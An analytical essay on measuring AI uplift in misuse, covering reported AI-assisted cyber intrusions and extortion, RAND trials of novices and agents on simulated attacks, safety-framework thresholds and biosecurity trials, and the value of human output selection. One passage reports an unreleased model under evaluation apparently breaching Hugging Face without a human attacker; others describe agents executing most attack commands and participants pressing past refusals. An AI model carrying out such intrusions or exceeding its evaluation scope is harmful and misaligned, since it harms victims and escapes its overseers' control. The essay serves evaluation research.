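- The AI-written tools did the basic job but broke in unusual cases, and nobody had refined them.
- The intruder left attack plans, stolen passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

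The failures are the best evidence, because they show what happened when the intruder had to supply something the model hadn't. The intruder's notes record repeated failures against up-to-date systems and describe one victim's key systems as well protected. Rough code is weaker evidence, since a skilled programmer in a hurry might not tidy it up. The intruder also moved on to easier targets, but that could simply be efficient for a criminal with thousands of potential victims.

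AWS concludes that an operation of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. The variety of tools makes this plausible, but AWS had no similar operation without AI to compare it with, and the methods were well known. The case is unusually well documented because the intruder was careless. More careful operators leave less evidence, so the cases investigators see probably include too many people like this one and too few who use AI well.

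### Better records from 2026

The security firm Gambit counted individual commands in an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* reports that one person wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, and that Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to government computers.

That figure has a clear unit and looks similar to the 80 to 90% in the espionage campaign. But the hacker wrote about one prompt for every five commands, or some 120 prompts per agency, while the spies stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because a prompt is a smaller intervention than a critical decision. Still, they suggest that operators can steer the AI by very different amounts even when it carries out a similar share of the actions.

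The extent of the damage is disputed. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, but Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* notes that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved.

The Mexican hacker struggled to turn the stolen access into money, and so did a person in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks, according to Lawfare. A count of successful intrusions would not have shown this difficulty.

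The security firm Sysdig described an attack in June 2026, known as JadePuffer, as extortion driven from end to end by a language model. CyberScoop reports that the agent did not complete every step. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, relays a colleague's view that a person was still directing the model and seemed unskilled. The attackers had locked the victim's data without keeping the keys to unlock it, and had supplied no address for payment. Either the person or the agent could have noticed these mistakes, so we can't tell from them who was at fault. But the attack shows that an agent can perform nearly all the actions in an extortion attempt that cannot work.

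Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of attackers. A single political activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14. Across the cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm separately because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

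Anthropic defines uplift here as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but the cases only show what attackers did with AI. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable, so they are weak evidence about the typical attacker.

A larger sample gives some idea of how much technical skill matters. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. It gives each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variance in the rest of the score.

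The espionage group got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacks. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out for getting an agent to link many stages into one operation, which is a form of collaborative skill. But the scores are Anthropic's judgements rather than measurements of harm, and they cover only people the company caught. If Anthropic tends to notice unskilled users only when the model has done a lot for them, technical skill will look less important than it is.

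### Novices, technical users and an agent on the same tasks

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from two studies by the research organisation RAND. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), in which a randomly chosen half of the 157 participants had access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants were either novices or people with technical skills, some of whom had worked in or studied cybersecurity. They attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks, on deliberately vulnerable systems.

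In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

| | Novices | Technical participants | Agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest chain | 18 points more finished with AI | 5 points more finished with AI | Solved |
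| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Solved |
| Speed | Finishers 2.2 times faster with AI | Finishers 1.4 times faster with AI | Under an hour per challenge |

The agent's model fees came to less than $20 for all the challenges together. The people had had eight hours.

In the first study, most of AI's effects on finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Novices seem to have gained more on the easiest chain, but the trial was too small to establish this. Even if all 157 people had attempted that chain in four equal groups, and about half had finished, the 13-point gap between the two gains would have a standard error of about 16 points. The speed figures also leave out everyone who didn't finish. If AI helped some slower people finish, they understate the time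 it saved.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to carry on. Refusals hindered some of them. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

RAND changed both the model and the way of using it between the two studies, so the agent's success doesn't show how much each change contributed. Testing a 2025 model as an agent, and giving novices a 2026 model as a chatbot, would separate the two effects. No novices took part in the second study, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a reasonable one given how simple the prompts were. One model also used progress that an earlier model had made on the same system, which saved it time. Nobody was defending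 the systems, as someone might be in a real company.

Another comparison comes from a capture-the-flag contest, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The participants had an AI assistant, and the researchers also ran 12 autonomous setups that paired four agent systems with three Claude models. The best setup scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32.

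Most teams would therefore have done better by handing the contest to that agent, while the winning team would have done worse. But the researchers learned which of the 12 setups was best only by running them all, so a team choosing in advance might have picked a weaker one.

Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. The agents avoided this problem by writing their own instructions. Participants who knew little about security but had a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while those with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. These results fit the idea that working with AI is a separate skill, but the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so the measure partly reflects security practice. They also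 classed only three participants as security experts.

The training company Hack The Box reports that in its own contest, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.7. This is weak evidence that experts gained less, because the contest didn't assign AI at random and a ratio tends to shrink when the baseline is higher.

### The value of the remaining decisions

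When people use a chatbot for an attack, their skill can affect every step. But if an agent can finish the technical work after a simple request, a novice and a professional will get much the same technical result. The novice's uplift is then roughly the agent's score minus what the novice could do alone. Evaluators learn almost nothing about the novice from this figure, and would learn more by asking how much the outcome depends on who makes the few remaining decisions.

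Researchers could measure the operator's contribution by running the same agent on a practice network and changing only who makes the decisions. Suppose the agent completes 60% of exercises when a simple program approves every step, 62% when novices decide and 80% when professionals decide. If novices complete 2% without AI, their uplift is 60 points, but their decisions add only 2 points over the simple program. The professionals' decisions add 20 points, even if both groups make just five decisions among thousands of actions.

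The exercises would have to continue past the break-in, because some of the important decisions come later. Getting into twice as many companies doesn't help a criminal who can't turn any of the break-ins into money. If the aim is espionage or sabotage, however, access may be all the attacker needs.

The human part can also shrink without the operator learning anything. Building a framework was the hardest part of the espionage campaign in 2025, but by September 2026 Anthropic found that publicly available software reproduced much of that framework. Later attackers could use other people's work without having the skill to do it themselves. Checking results should also matter less as models make up fewer of them. Choosing a target seems more likely to remain a human decision, because it depends on what the attacker wants. But Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes a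 possible exception, a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that involved an unreleased OpenAI model undergoing an internal evaluation and apparently had no human attacker.

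## Which operator should a misuse evaluation assume?

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. Most thresholds name or imply an operator, so whether a model reaches one can depend on who operates it in the test.

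### Operators in the current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, covers Google DeepMind's models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI restated its Critical threshold for cyberattacks while preparing to release its Astra model.

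| Threshold | Operator | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "A well-resourced team" | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
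| OpenAI, Critical, cyberattacks | Nobody, or someone who supplies only "a high level desired goal" | Not stated |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI |

The well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top universities. Without the model, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic added a separate threshold about moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, then revised the threshold for well-resourced teams in May 2026 to better match the threat it worries about. Its idea of the most capable operator therefore seems to have changed.

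Google describes its operators by their resources instead of their knowledge. A virologist with a garage laboratory and a student both fit that description, although a model might help them in very different ways. In April, Google added a lower threshold with the same operator, for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks makes almost no allowance for a skilled operator. One of its two conditions is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". A model that needed an expert's decision a few times per attack would not meet that condition. But the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 intervened only about that often, so such a model could still be very dangerous if professionals used it.

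OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company considered its framework outdated. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Control participants now get some AI help from the ordinary internet, so a trial will tend to understate uplift as either company defines it.

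### How the same model passes and fails

Suppose a developer tests a model on a harmless stand-in for making a known weapon and treats a gain of 10 percentage points in the success rate as dangerous. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Operator | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates new to AI | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Biology graduates with a year's practice with AI | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
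| Specialist team | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

The model passes if the developer recruits specialists or graduates who are new to AI, and fails if it recruits graduates who are practised at using AI. Either group of graduates would fit the wording of Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold.

The threshold for known weapons also does not specify how many operators must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's version because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If it means 0.01%, no trial of ordinary size could show that a model was below the threshold.

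Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires a control arm in which teams have a specialist but no model, because it concerns whether a model can replace a specialist. Suppose teams succeed 20% of the time with only the internet, 55% with the model, and 60% with a world-leading specialist but no model. An ordinary uplift trial would compare only the first two groups and measure a gain of 35 percentage points. It would need the third group to show that the model is nearly as useful as the specialist.

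Developers sometimes test one kind of operator to learn about another. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to look for ideas for biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, and concluded that the model struggled to come up with creative or novel threats.

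Having experts pose as beginners is a sensible way to study a beginner's first questions, because experts can recognise a dangerous answer. But a real beginner might pick the wrong idea from the model's list. An expert who wasn't posing as a beginner would ask better questions, so the result also doesn't show what an expert could get from the model by trying as hard as possible.

The same mismatch can occur when a model crosses a threshold. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, partly because it could save even experts a lot of time. That is evidence of a capable model, but saving an expert time is different from enabling a science graduate to do something new. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google's vice president of responsibility said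 in July that the company's own models had not reached a critical level. Both judgements could be right, since the models and thresholds differ.

### The case for testing novices

Most people have no training in biology, so most of those who might want to commit mass murder are novices. Even a tiny increase in each novice's chance of success could therefore add up to a large risk.

Lack of knowledge may also be what stops novices, and a language model can supply that knowledge. An expert who already knows how to make a pathogen may lack money, materials or the wish to harm anyone, and a model helps much less with those. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its next models could increase the risk of biological weapons, especially when used by people with little or no scientific expertise.

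Novices are also easier to study. Researchers can recruit them in large numbers and clearly measure their success at a set procedure, such as growing cells.

### The case for testing experts

Experts start closer to success, so a model may need to solve only one remaining problem for them. They can describe that problem precisely and notice when the answer is wrong. If a model gradually gets better at biology, experts might be able to do something dangerous with it well before novices could. A company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would then learn of the danger late.

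Past attackers also included trained people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. Its attempts at biological attacks failed, and in one of them it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. A model that caught such a mistake would have helped the cult far more than one that gave a general introduction to microbiology.

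However, experts will not always be the first to cross a threshold. They gain less when a model can do the whole task after a simple request, as RAND's agent did on its simulated cyberattacks, and a novice could then cross the threshold as soon as an expert. Experts are more likely to be first when the work is long and someone has to catch the model's mistakes, as is still the case in most laboratory biology.

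### Counting actors as well as gains

One way to compare the two groups is to estimate how many extra attacks would succeed because of the model:

extra successes = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of people who try, p₀ is each person's chance of success without the model, and p₁ is the chance with it. In this invented example, the model stays the same and only the number of novices changes.

| | Novices | Experts |
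|---|---|---|
| Chance without the model | 0.001% | 20% |
| Chance with the model | 0.01% | 22% |
| Relative gain | 10 times | 1.1 times |
| Absolute gain | 0.009 points | 2 points |
| Extra successes if 1,000 novices and 10 experts try | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Extra successes if 5,000 novices and 10 experts try | 0.45 | 0.2 |

With 1,000 novices, the experts account for more of the added risk, even though the model multiplies each novice's chance of success by ten and barely changes an expert's. The novices account for more if there are 5,000 of them. The two groups contribute equally at about 222 novices per expert (2 ÷ 0.009). Nobody knows the real ratio, and trials can't determine it because they measure only the chances of success.

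The answer could also change with the harm each successful attack does and the number of people who try. If an expert's successful attack did ten times as much harm as a novice's, it would take about 2,220 novices per expert for the novices to matter equally. But a model might also persuade more people to try, as the "onboarding" uplift in Aguirre and colleagues' cyberattack trial suggests. If 1,000 novices would try without the model and 5,000 with it, the expected number of successful novices would rise by 0.49, from 0.01 to 0.5. If 1,000 tried in both cases, it would rise by only 0.09.

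No practical trial could measure the gains in the table directly. If researchers gave the model to 1,000 novices, they would expect 0.1 successes. Detecting the experts' gain would take about 13,000 experts. Researchers therefore use easier tasks, and someone has to judge what a gain on the easier task implies for the harder one. A null result among novices is reassuring only if that judgement is sound and the number of people who would try is not enormous.

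### What a null result leaves open

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, argues in a METR post on its policy lessons that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it. Many people may be slow to learn to use a model well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. In the trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

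Suppose a trial rules out an average gain of more than 8 percentage points. If participants got all the help the model could give, practised users would also gain at most 8 points. If participants got only a quarter of that help, practised users might gain as many as 32. The trial alone doesn't show how much of the available help participants got, so a null result could mean that the model is weak or that its users were inexperienced.

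A model's maximum capability is a poor guide to what people achieve with it. In both Bean and colleagues' medical study and the Active Site trial, people using models did far worse than the models' test scores suggested. Anyone who relied on the virology scores would have greatly overestimated the danger from novices at that time.

Righetti partly accepts this. He thinks the trial suggests the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and he suspects it will take more data to show whether uploading images helps. The trial's data also don't strongly support the idea that inexperience held people back, since participants who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells.

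For ordinary novices using the models of 2025, the reply is convincing. It is much weaker for the few who try hardest and for people who use a model two years after its release. How much these people gain from practice with AI also depends on the task. Within days, someone can learn to ask for a list of possible faults or to send a photograph of a cell culture. Good bench technique takes longer to learn, and better prompting cannot replace it. The gap between trial results and model capability should therefore close faster for planning and troubleshooting than for physical work.

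### Lower and upper estimates

Novice trials and tests with skilled teams usually differ in more than the operator's skill. If skill were the only difference, it would be reasonable to treat the average gain in the novice trial as a lower bound on misuse and the most that the skilled team can get out of the model as an upper bound.

Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory and models without the usual filters. A real attacker would have to obtain materials in secret and get past the safeguards, so the trial could overstate the attacker's gain. Righetti says researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. The upper estimate can be too low, because outsiders might find better methods than the testers did. Google acknowledges in its framework that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company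 puts into testing them.

Some tests give neither estimate. Turner also describes a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to design an experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance after it started. This test measures what the model can do alone in a well-equipped facility. OpenAI has not yet set a performance level that would indicate concerning uplift. To do so, it would need to estimate what a particular kind of person could achieve there without the model.

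### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of the Active Site trial came out. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of novices finishing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
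| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated the novices. Their median forecasts for the two arms differ by 10 points, and the superforecasters' differ by 8, so the two groups expected similar gains from the model. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner. Only 17 of them gave forecasts, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

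The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

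A small change makes sense because the trial tested novices, while the outbreak could come from an expert or an accident in a professional laboratory. The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions fit this explanation. Their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without them. A fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the estimated risk.

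They did not expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and that 11% would in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is one or two more people than the four who succeeded in 2025. These forecasts deserve caution because the same people had misjudged the first trial. Parry and colleagues also note that progress on benchmarks has been faster than most forecasters expected.

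### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators must choose an operator, but they can give readers enough information to consider a different one. They should start by naming the threat and the people most likely to carry it out. For known weapons, these might be science graduates with a lot of practice using AI, and for novel weapons, a funded team of specialists. Evaluators should then report the average gain for the people they tested, the uncertainty in that average, and the number who succeeded in each arm.

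An evaluation should report the best performers' results separately, because misuse depends on a small number of determined people. The single best result is a poor measure because it is partly luck and tends to rise with the number of participants. Comparing the top tenth of participants in each arm is better, since both arms will include some lucky people. If hardly anyone finishes the task, the evaluation can compare how far participants got. It would be worrying if a model moved the top tenth from step 12 to step 20, even if the average stayed the same.

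Evaluators should also score the model alone on the same task with the same materials. For laboratory work, they should report the score on a written substitute alongside the trial's result, not in place of it.

The next figure is an estimate of the most the model can do when skilled people use it. They should have a stated number of hours to build tools, try different prompts and choose among several attempts. Companies have sometimes neglected this work. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best one. The estimate should come from new tasks, because a setup that happened to do well on the practice tasks will look better on those tasks than it really is.

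Readers also need measurements of the operators' skill, both in the subject and with AI. A description such as "novices with four hours of training" is useful, but scores on a short test with known answers would let readers compare trials. Simple facts about how operators used the AI also help, such as the share who never uploaded an image.

A reassuring result should be relied on only for a limited time, because companies release new models quickly. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial. Righetti suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each model between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a major biology benchmark. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. Righetti considers skilled staff the main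 shortage.

Six months is a convention, and a result should expire sooner after some events, such as a major update to the model or the release of a tool that makes the model much easier to use. A finding of danger doesn't need the same expiry date, because users will rarely get worse at using the same model.

Righetti's schedule also assumes that a company can undo its decision. If a new trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so it should base the decision to publish them on the estimate for the best operators, with an allowance for improvement.

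## How much does a person add by choosing the best output?

Skilled users often run a model several times and keep the best attempt. This is a form of curation, which means selecting, editing or discarding a model's outputs before anyone else sees them. Curation can make a model look far more capable than it is on a typical try, but it can also be a real contribution by the user. The most that selection can add is simple to calculate, and how close a person gets to that maximum depends on whether they can recognise a good output.

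### What extra tries can add

Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of tries. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. In general, if the success rate per try is p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The formula holds only if every try has the same chance of success and no try affects another. It can mislead when p is an average over many tasks. If a model succeeds on 4% of tries at half the tasks and never succeeds at the other half, its average is still 2%, but 100 tries at each task would solve only 49% of the tasks.

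Many outputs vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. If Φ(x) is the share of outputs with quality below x, the chance that all n outputs fall below x is Φ(x)^n, which determines the average quality of the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 outputs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in work therefore improves the best output by less than the one before.

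The gain also depends on how much the outputs differ. If a model's poems average 50 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 should score about 75. With a standard deviation of 2, it should score only about 55. Kreminski (2025), in *Endless Forms Most Similar*, notes that training language models to follow instructions seems to make their outputs less varied. That would reduce how much a person can add by choosing among them.

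In Anthropic's protocol-writing test, submitting the best of Claude Mythos Preview's five solo attempts instead of a typical one would have avoided about a quarter of the critical failures, but only if the person choosing could tell which attempt was best.

### Recognising the good output

Evaluators can score repeated tries in three ways. A single-try score is the success rate of one output taken at random. An any-of-k score, which programmers often call pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k outputs is right. A chosen-from-k score counts only the output that a person or program picks from the k, so it is the score that matters to a user who has to act on one answer.

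Suppose someone reviews 100 outputs from the model with the 2% success rate, accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, and submits one of the accepted outputs at random. On average they accept 1.8 right outputs and 4.9 wrong ones, so the submitted output is right only 27% of the time.

| Score | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single try | 2% |
| Chosen from 100 by someone who guesses | 2% |
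| Chosen from 100 by the person above | 27% |
| Chosen from 100 by a perfect judge | 87% |
| Any of 100 | 87% |

With 1,000 outputs, the any-of-k score would be almost 100%, but this person would still be right 27% of the time, because the number of wrong outputs they accept would grow as fast as the number of right ones. Better judgement would help more than extra outputs. With 100 outputs, a second check with the same accuracy would raise the person's score to about 74%, provided the two checks didn't tend to make the same mistakes.

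When quality is a matter of degree, the gain from choosing is proportional to the chooser's accuracy. If a person's ratings and the true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the chosen output's average advantage over a random one is r times that of the best output. Someone whose ratings correlate at 0.5 with quality gains about 1.25 standard deviations by choosing from 100 outputs, which is less than a perfect judge gains by choosing from 10.

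### Automatic checkers and expert judgement

If a program can determine with certainty whether an output is right, the chosen-from-k score equals the any-of-k score. Proof checkers do this for formal proofs, and software tests come close for code, although they can miss bugs. Selection by such a program counts as the system's contribution, because anyone who runs the same model with the same checker gets the same benefit. The score then measures the model and checker together, for a stated number of tries.

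Someone still has to write the tests or state the theorem in a form the checker can read. Later users don't have to repeat that work when one checker works for thousands of problems. But if every problem needs its own checker, the work is part of the operator's contribution each time.

An expert's skill at choosing outputs doesn't transfer to other users. If a novice who can't tell good outputs from bad ones gets the same 100 outputs, the success rate falls back to 2%. A score that depends on an expert's choice therefore measures the expert and the model together. The same caution applies to announced scientific results if experts picked them out of many failed attempts.

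In a misuse evaluation, the right score depends on how easily an attacker can test an output. Someone with 100 suggested ways to break into a computer may find out within minutes which of them work, without understanding why, though failed attempts might alert the owner. A beginner with 100 laboratory protocols might need weeks to test each one. An any-of-k score is a reasonable guide to some cyberattacks but would greatly overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

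A language model can also choose the best output. The MIT Press Reader's *Can AI Write Authentic Poetry?* describes older programs that generated many candidate poems and then selected a few, and notes that they were much better at generating than selecting. Models have since become useful judges, and Jahani and colleagues used one to compare logos. A judging model is part of the system, but it makes mistakes, as people do, so evaluators should report the score for the outputs it actually picks.

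### Poems with and without picking

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, measured the effect of human selection directly. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the first two lines of poems by professional poets such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and generated several continuations of each. Some participants saw the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best, and others saw one drawn at random from the same outputs. Each participant compared ten machine poems with the human originals. One set of participants earned money for correctly identifying the human poem, and another chose the poem they preferred.

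| Average number of pairs out of 10 | Hand-picked | Random | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the poems' origins | 5.37 | 6.55 | 5 |
| Preferred the human poem | 6.23 | 6.69 | 5 |

Having a person choose the machine's best poems did more to help them pass as human than to make people like them. It removed about three quarters of people's advantage over guessing when they tried to tell the machine's poems from human ones, but only about a quarter of the human poets' lead in popularity.

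The paper's subtitle refers to evidence that people "cannot differentiate" machine poetry from human poetry. That holds at most for the hand-picked poems, and the evidence for those is weak. Only 96 people judged the origins of those poems, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 5.0 to 5.8.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people compared GPT-2's poems with poems by amateurs and correctly identified which was which 50.2% of the time. The researchers had selected all the GPT-2 poems. Without the later comparison with randomly chosen GPT-2 poems, readers could easily have credited that result to GPT-2 alone.

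The paper's main text doesn't give the number of outputs the researchers chose from, so we can't compare the gain with the best-of-n arithmetic. The human poems had also been selected, since poets discard drafts and publishers reject most submissions. Comparing a random machine poem with a published poem by Angelou therefore compares the model's typical work with some of her best. This is a fair test of whether unfiltered machine poems can match published ones, but not of how typical first drafts compare.

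Porter and Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each, without choosing the best. Participants did slightly worse than chance at telling whether a person or the model had written a poem, and tended to prefer the model's poems. To do worse than chance, they must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The newer model apparently no longer needed human selection to pass this test. However, participants judged single poems instead of pairs, and the poems were different, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model.

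Both studies are too old to show how much picking adds to a current model's work. If a model's typical poem already passes as human, picking can hardly raise the share that pass, though it might still produce a better poem. Some recent comparisons don't measure the gain from picking either. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) compares one original human poem with one that a language model generated from the same prompt. A single pair can't show how much the model's poems vary, or how much someone would gain by choosing among them. Köbis and Mossink's design would work just as well with a model from 2026.

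### Counting choices in bits

Some writers have tried to measure curation in bits of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each answer can halve the remaining options, so picking one of n outputs takes log2(n) bits. That is two bits for a choice among four and about 6.6 for a choice among 100.

Choosing one of 100 poems adds at most 6.6 bits, and less if the choice is predictable. If 75 of the poems are gibberish, rejecting them accounts for two of those bits, and almost anyone could have done it. Only the other 4.6 bits can reflect the person's taste.

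The number of bits also limits how much selection can raise the chance of an unusual output. Choosing among 100 outputs can make any particular kind of output at most 100 times as likely to appear, and repeated choices multiply this limit. Someone who picks one of four continuations ten times in a row reads only 40 short passages but can add 20 bits, as much as by choosing from about a million complete texts. A single choice among 40 complete texts adds at most 5.3 bits.

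A writer known as janus built a tool called Loom for this kind of step-by-step selection. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes how Loom turns a story into a tree of alternative continuations by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. One of these stories contained a passage that seemed to show self-awareness. The post calls this a rigged demo, because janus explored the tree for a long time and kept a favourite story, and the post then quoted only the best parts. Janus has often published how many bits of selection went into such texts, counting a choice among four paragraphs as two bits. A full count for the quoted passage would also include the choice of what to quote.

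Gwern, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, extends the count to everything that went into one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney.

| Source of information | Estimated maximum, in bits |
|---|---|
| Personalization, from over 9,000 image ratings | 13 |
| Reference image for the style | 9 |
| Prompt of about eight words | 20 |
| 5–10 rounds of choosing among four images | 20 |
| Redrawing part of the image | 2.1 |
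| Choice of enlargement method | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

By this estimate, selection supplied less than a third of the information, and no more than a very short prompt supplied. Gwern puts a careless blog illustration at under 10 bits, so this image has about six times as much information and took perhaps 100 times as much work.

These figures are rough guesses, and at least one is not really a maximum. The 13 bits for personalization is log2(9,000), the information in choosing one item from 9,000. But 9,000 separate ratings could carry thousands of bits, even if few of them affected this particular image.

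Bits also measure how much selection a person did, not how well they chose. A person who picks the worst of 100 poems adds as many bits as one who picks the best. Gwern suggests showing people images from different stages of the process to see whether they like the later ones more, as the bits add up. That would be a useful test, but Gwern has not run it.

The number of bits also depends on the model. Some of Gwern's bits came from rejecting malformed or irrelevant images. A better model would produce fewer of those, so the person's measured contribution would fall even if they wanted and got exactly the same picture.

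Kreminski, of Santa Clara University and Midjourney, uses information theory to explain why so much AI-generated art looks alike. A short prompt supplies little information, so most of the details must come from the model, and people who write similar prompts get similar results. Kreminski points out that a finished image doesn't show how many others its maker rejected, but doesn't calculate how many bits anyone contributed.

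Kreminski also discusses ways to measure a tool's influence on its users, such as counting how many of the tool's word sequences survive in the final text. This works for editing but not for selection, because a person who reads 1,000 machine-written stories and publishes the best one unchanged would appear to have contributed nothing.

### Prompts and edits

In a *New Yorker* essay quoted by Willison (2024), the writer Ted Chiang estimates that a 10,000-word short story takes about 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt about 100. By that count, picking the best of 100 finished stories adds one choice to those made in writing the prompt.

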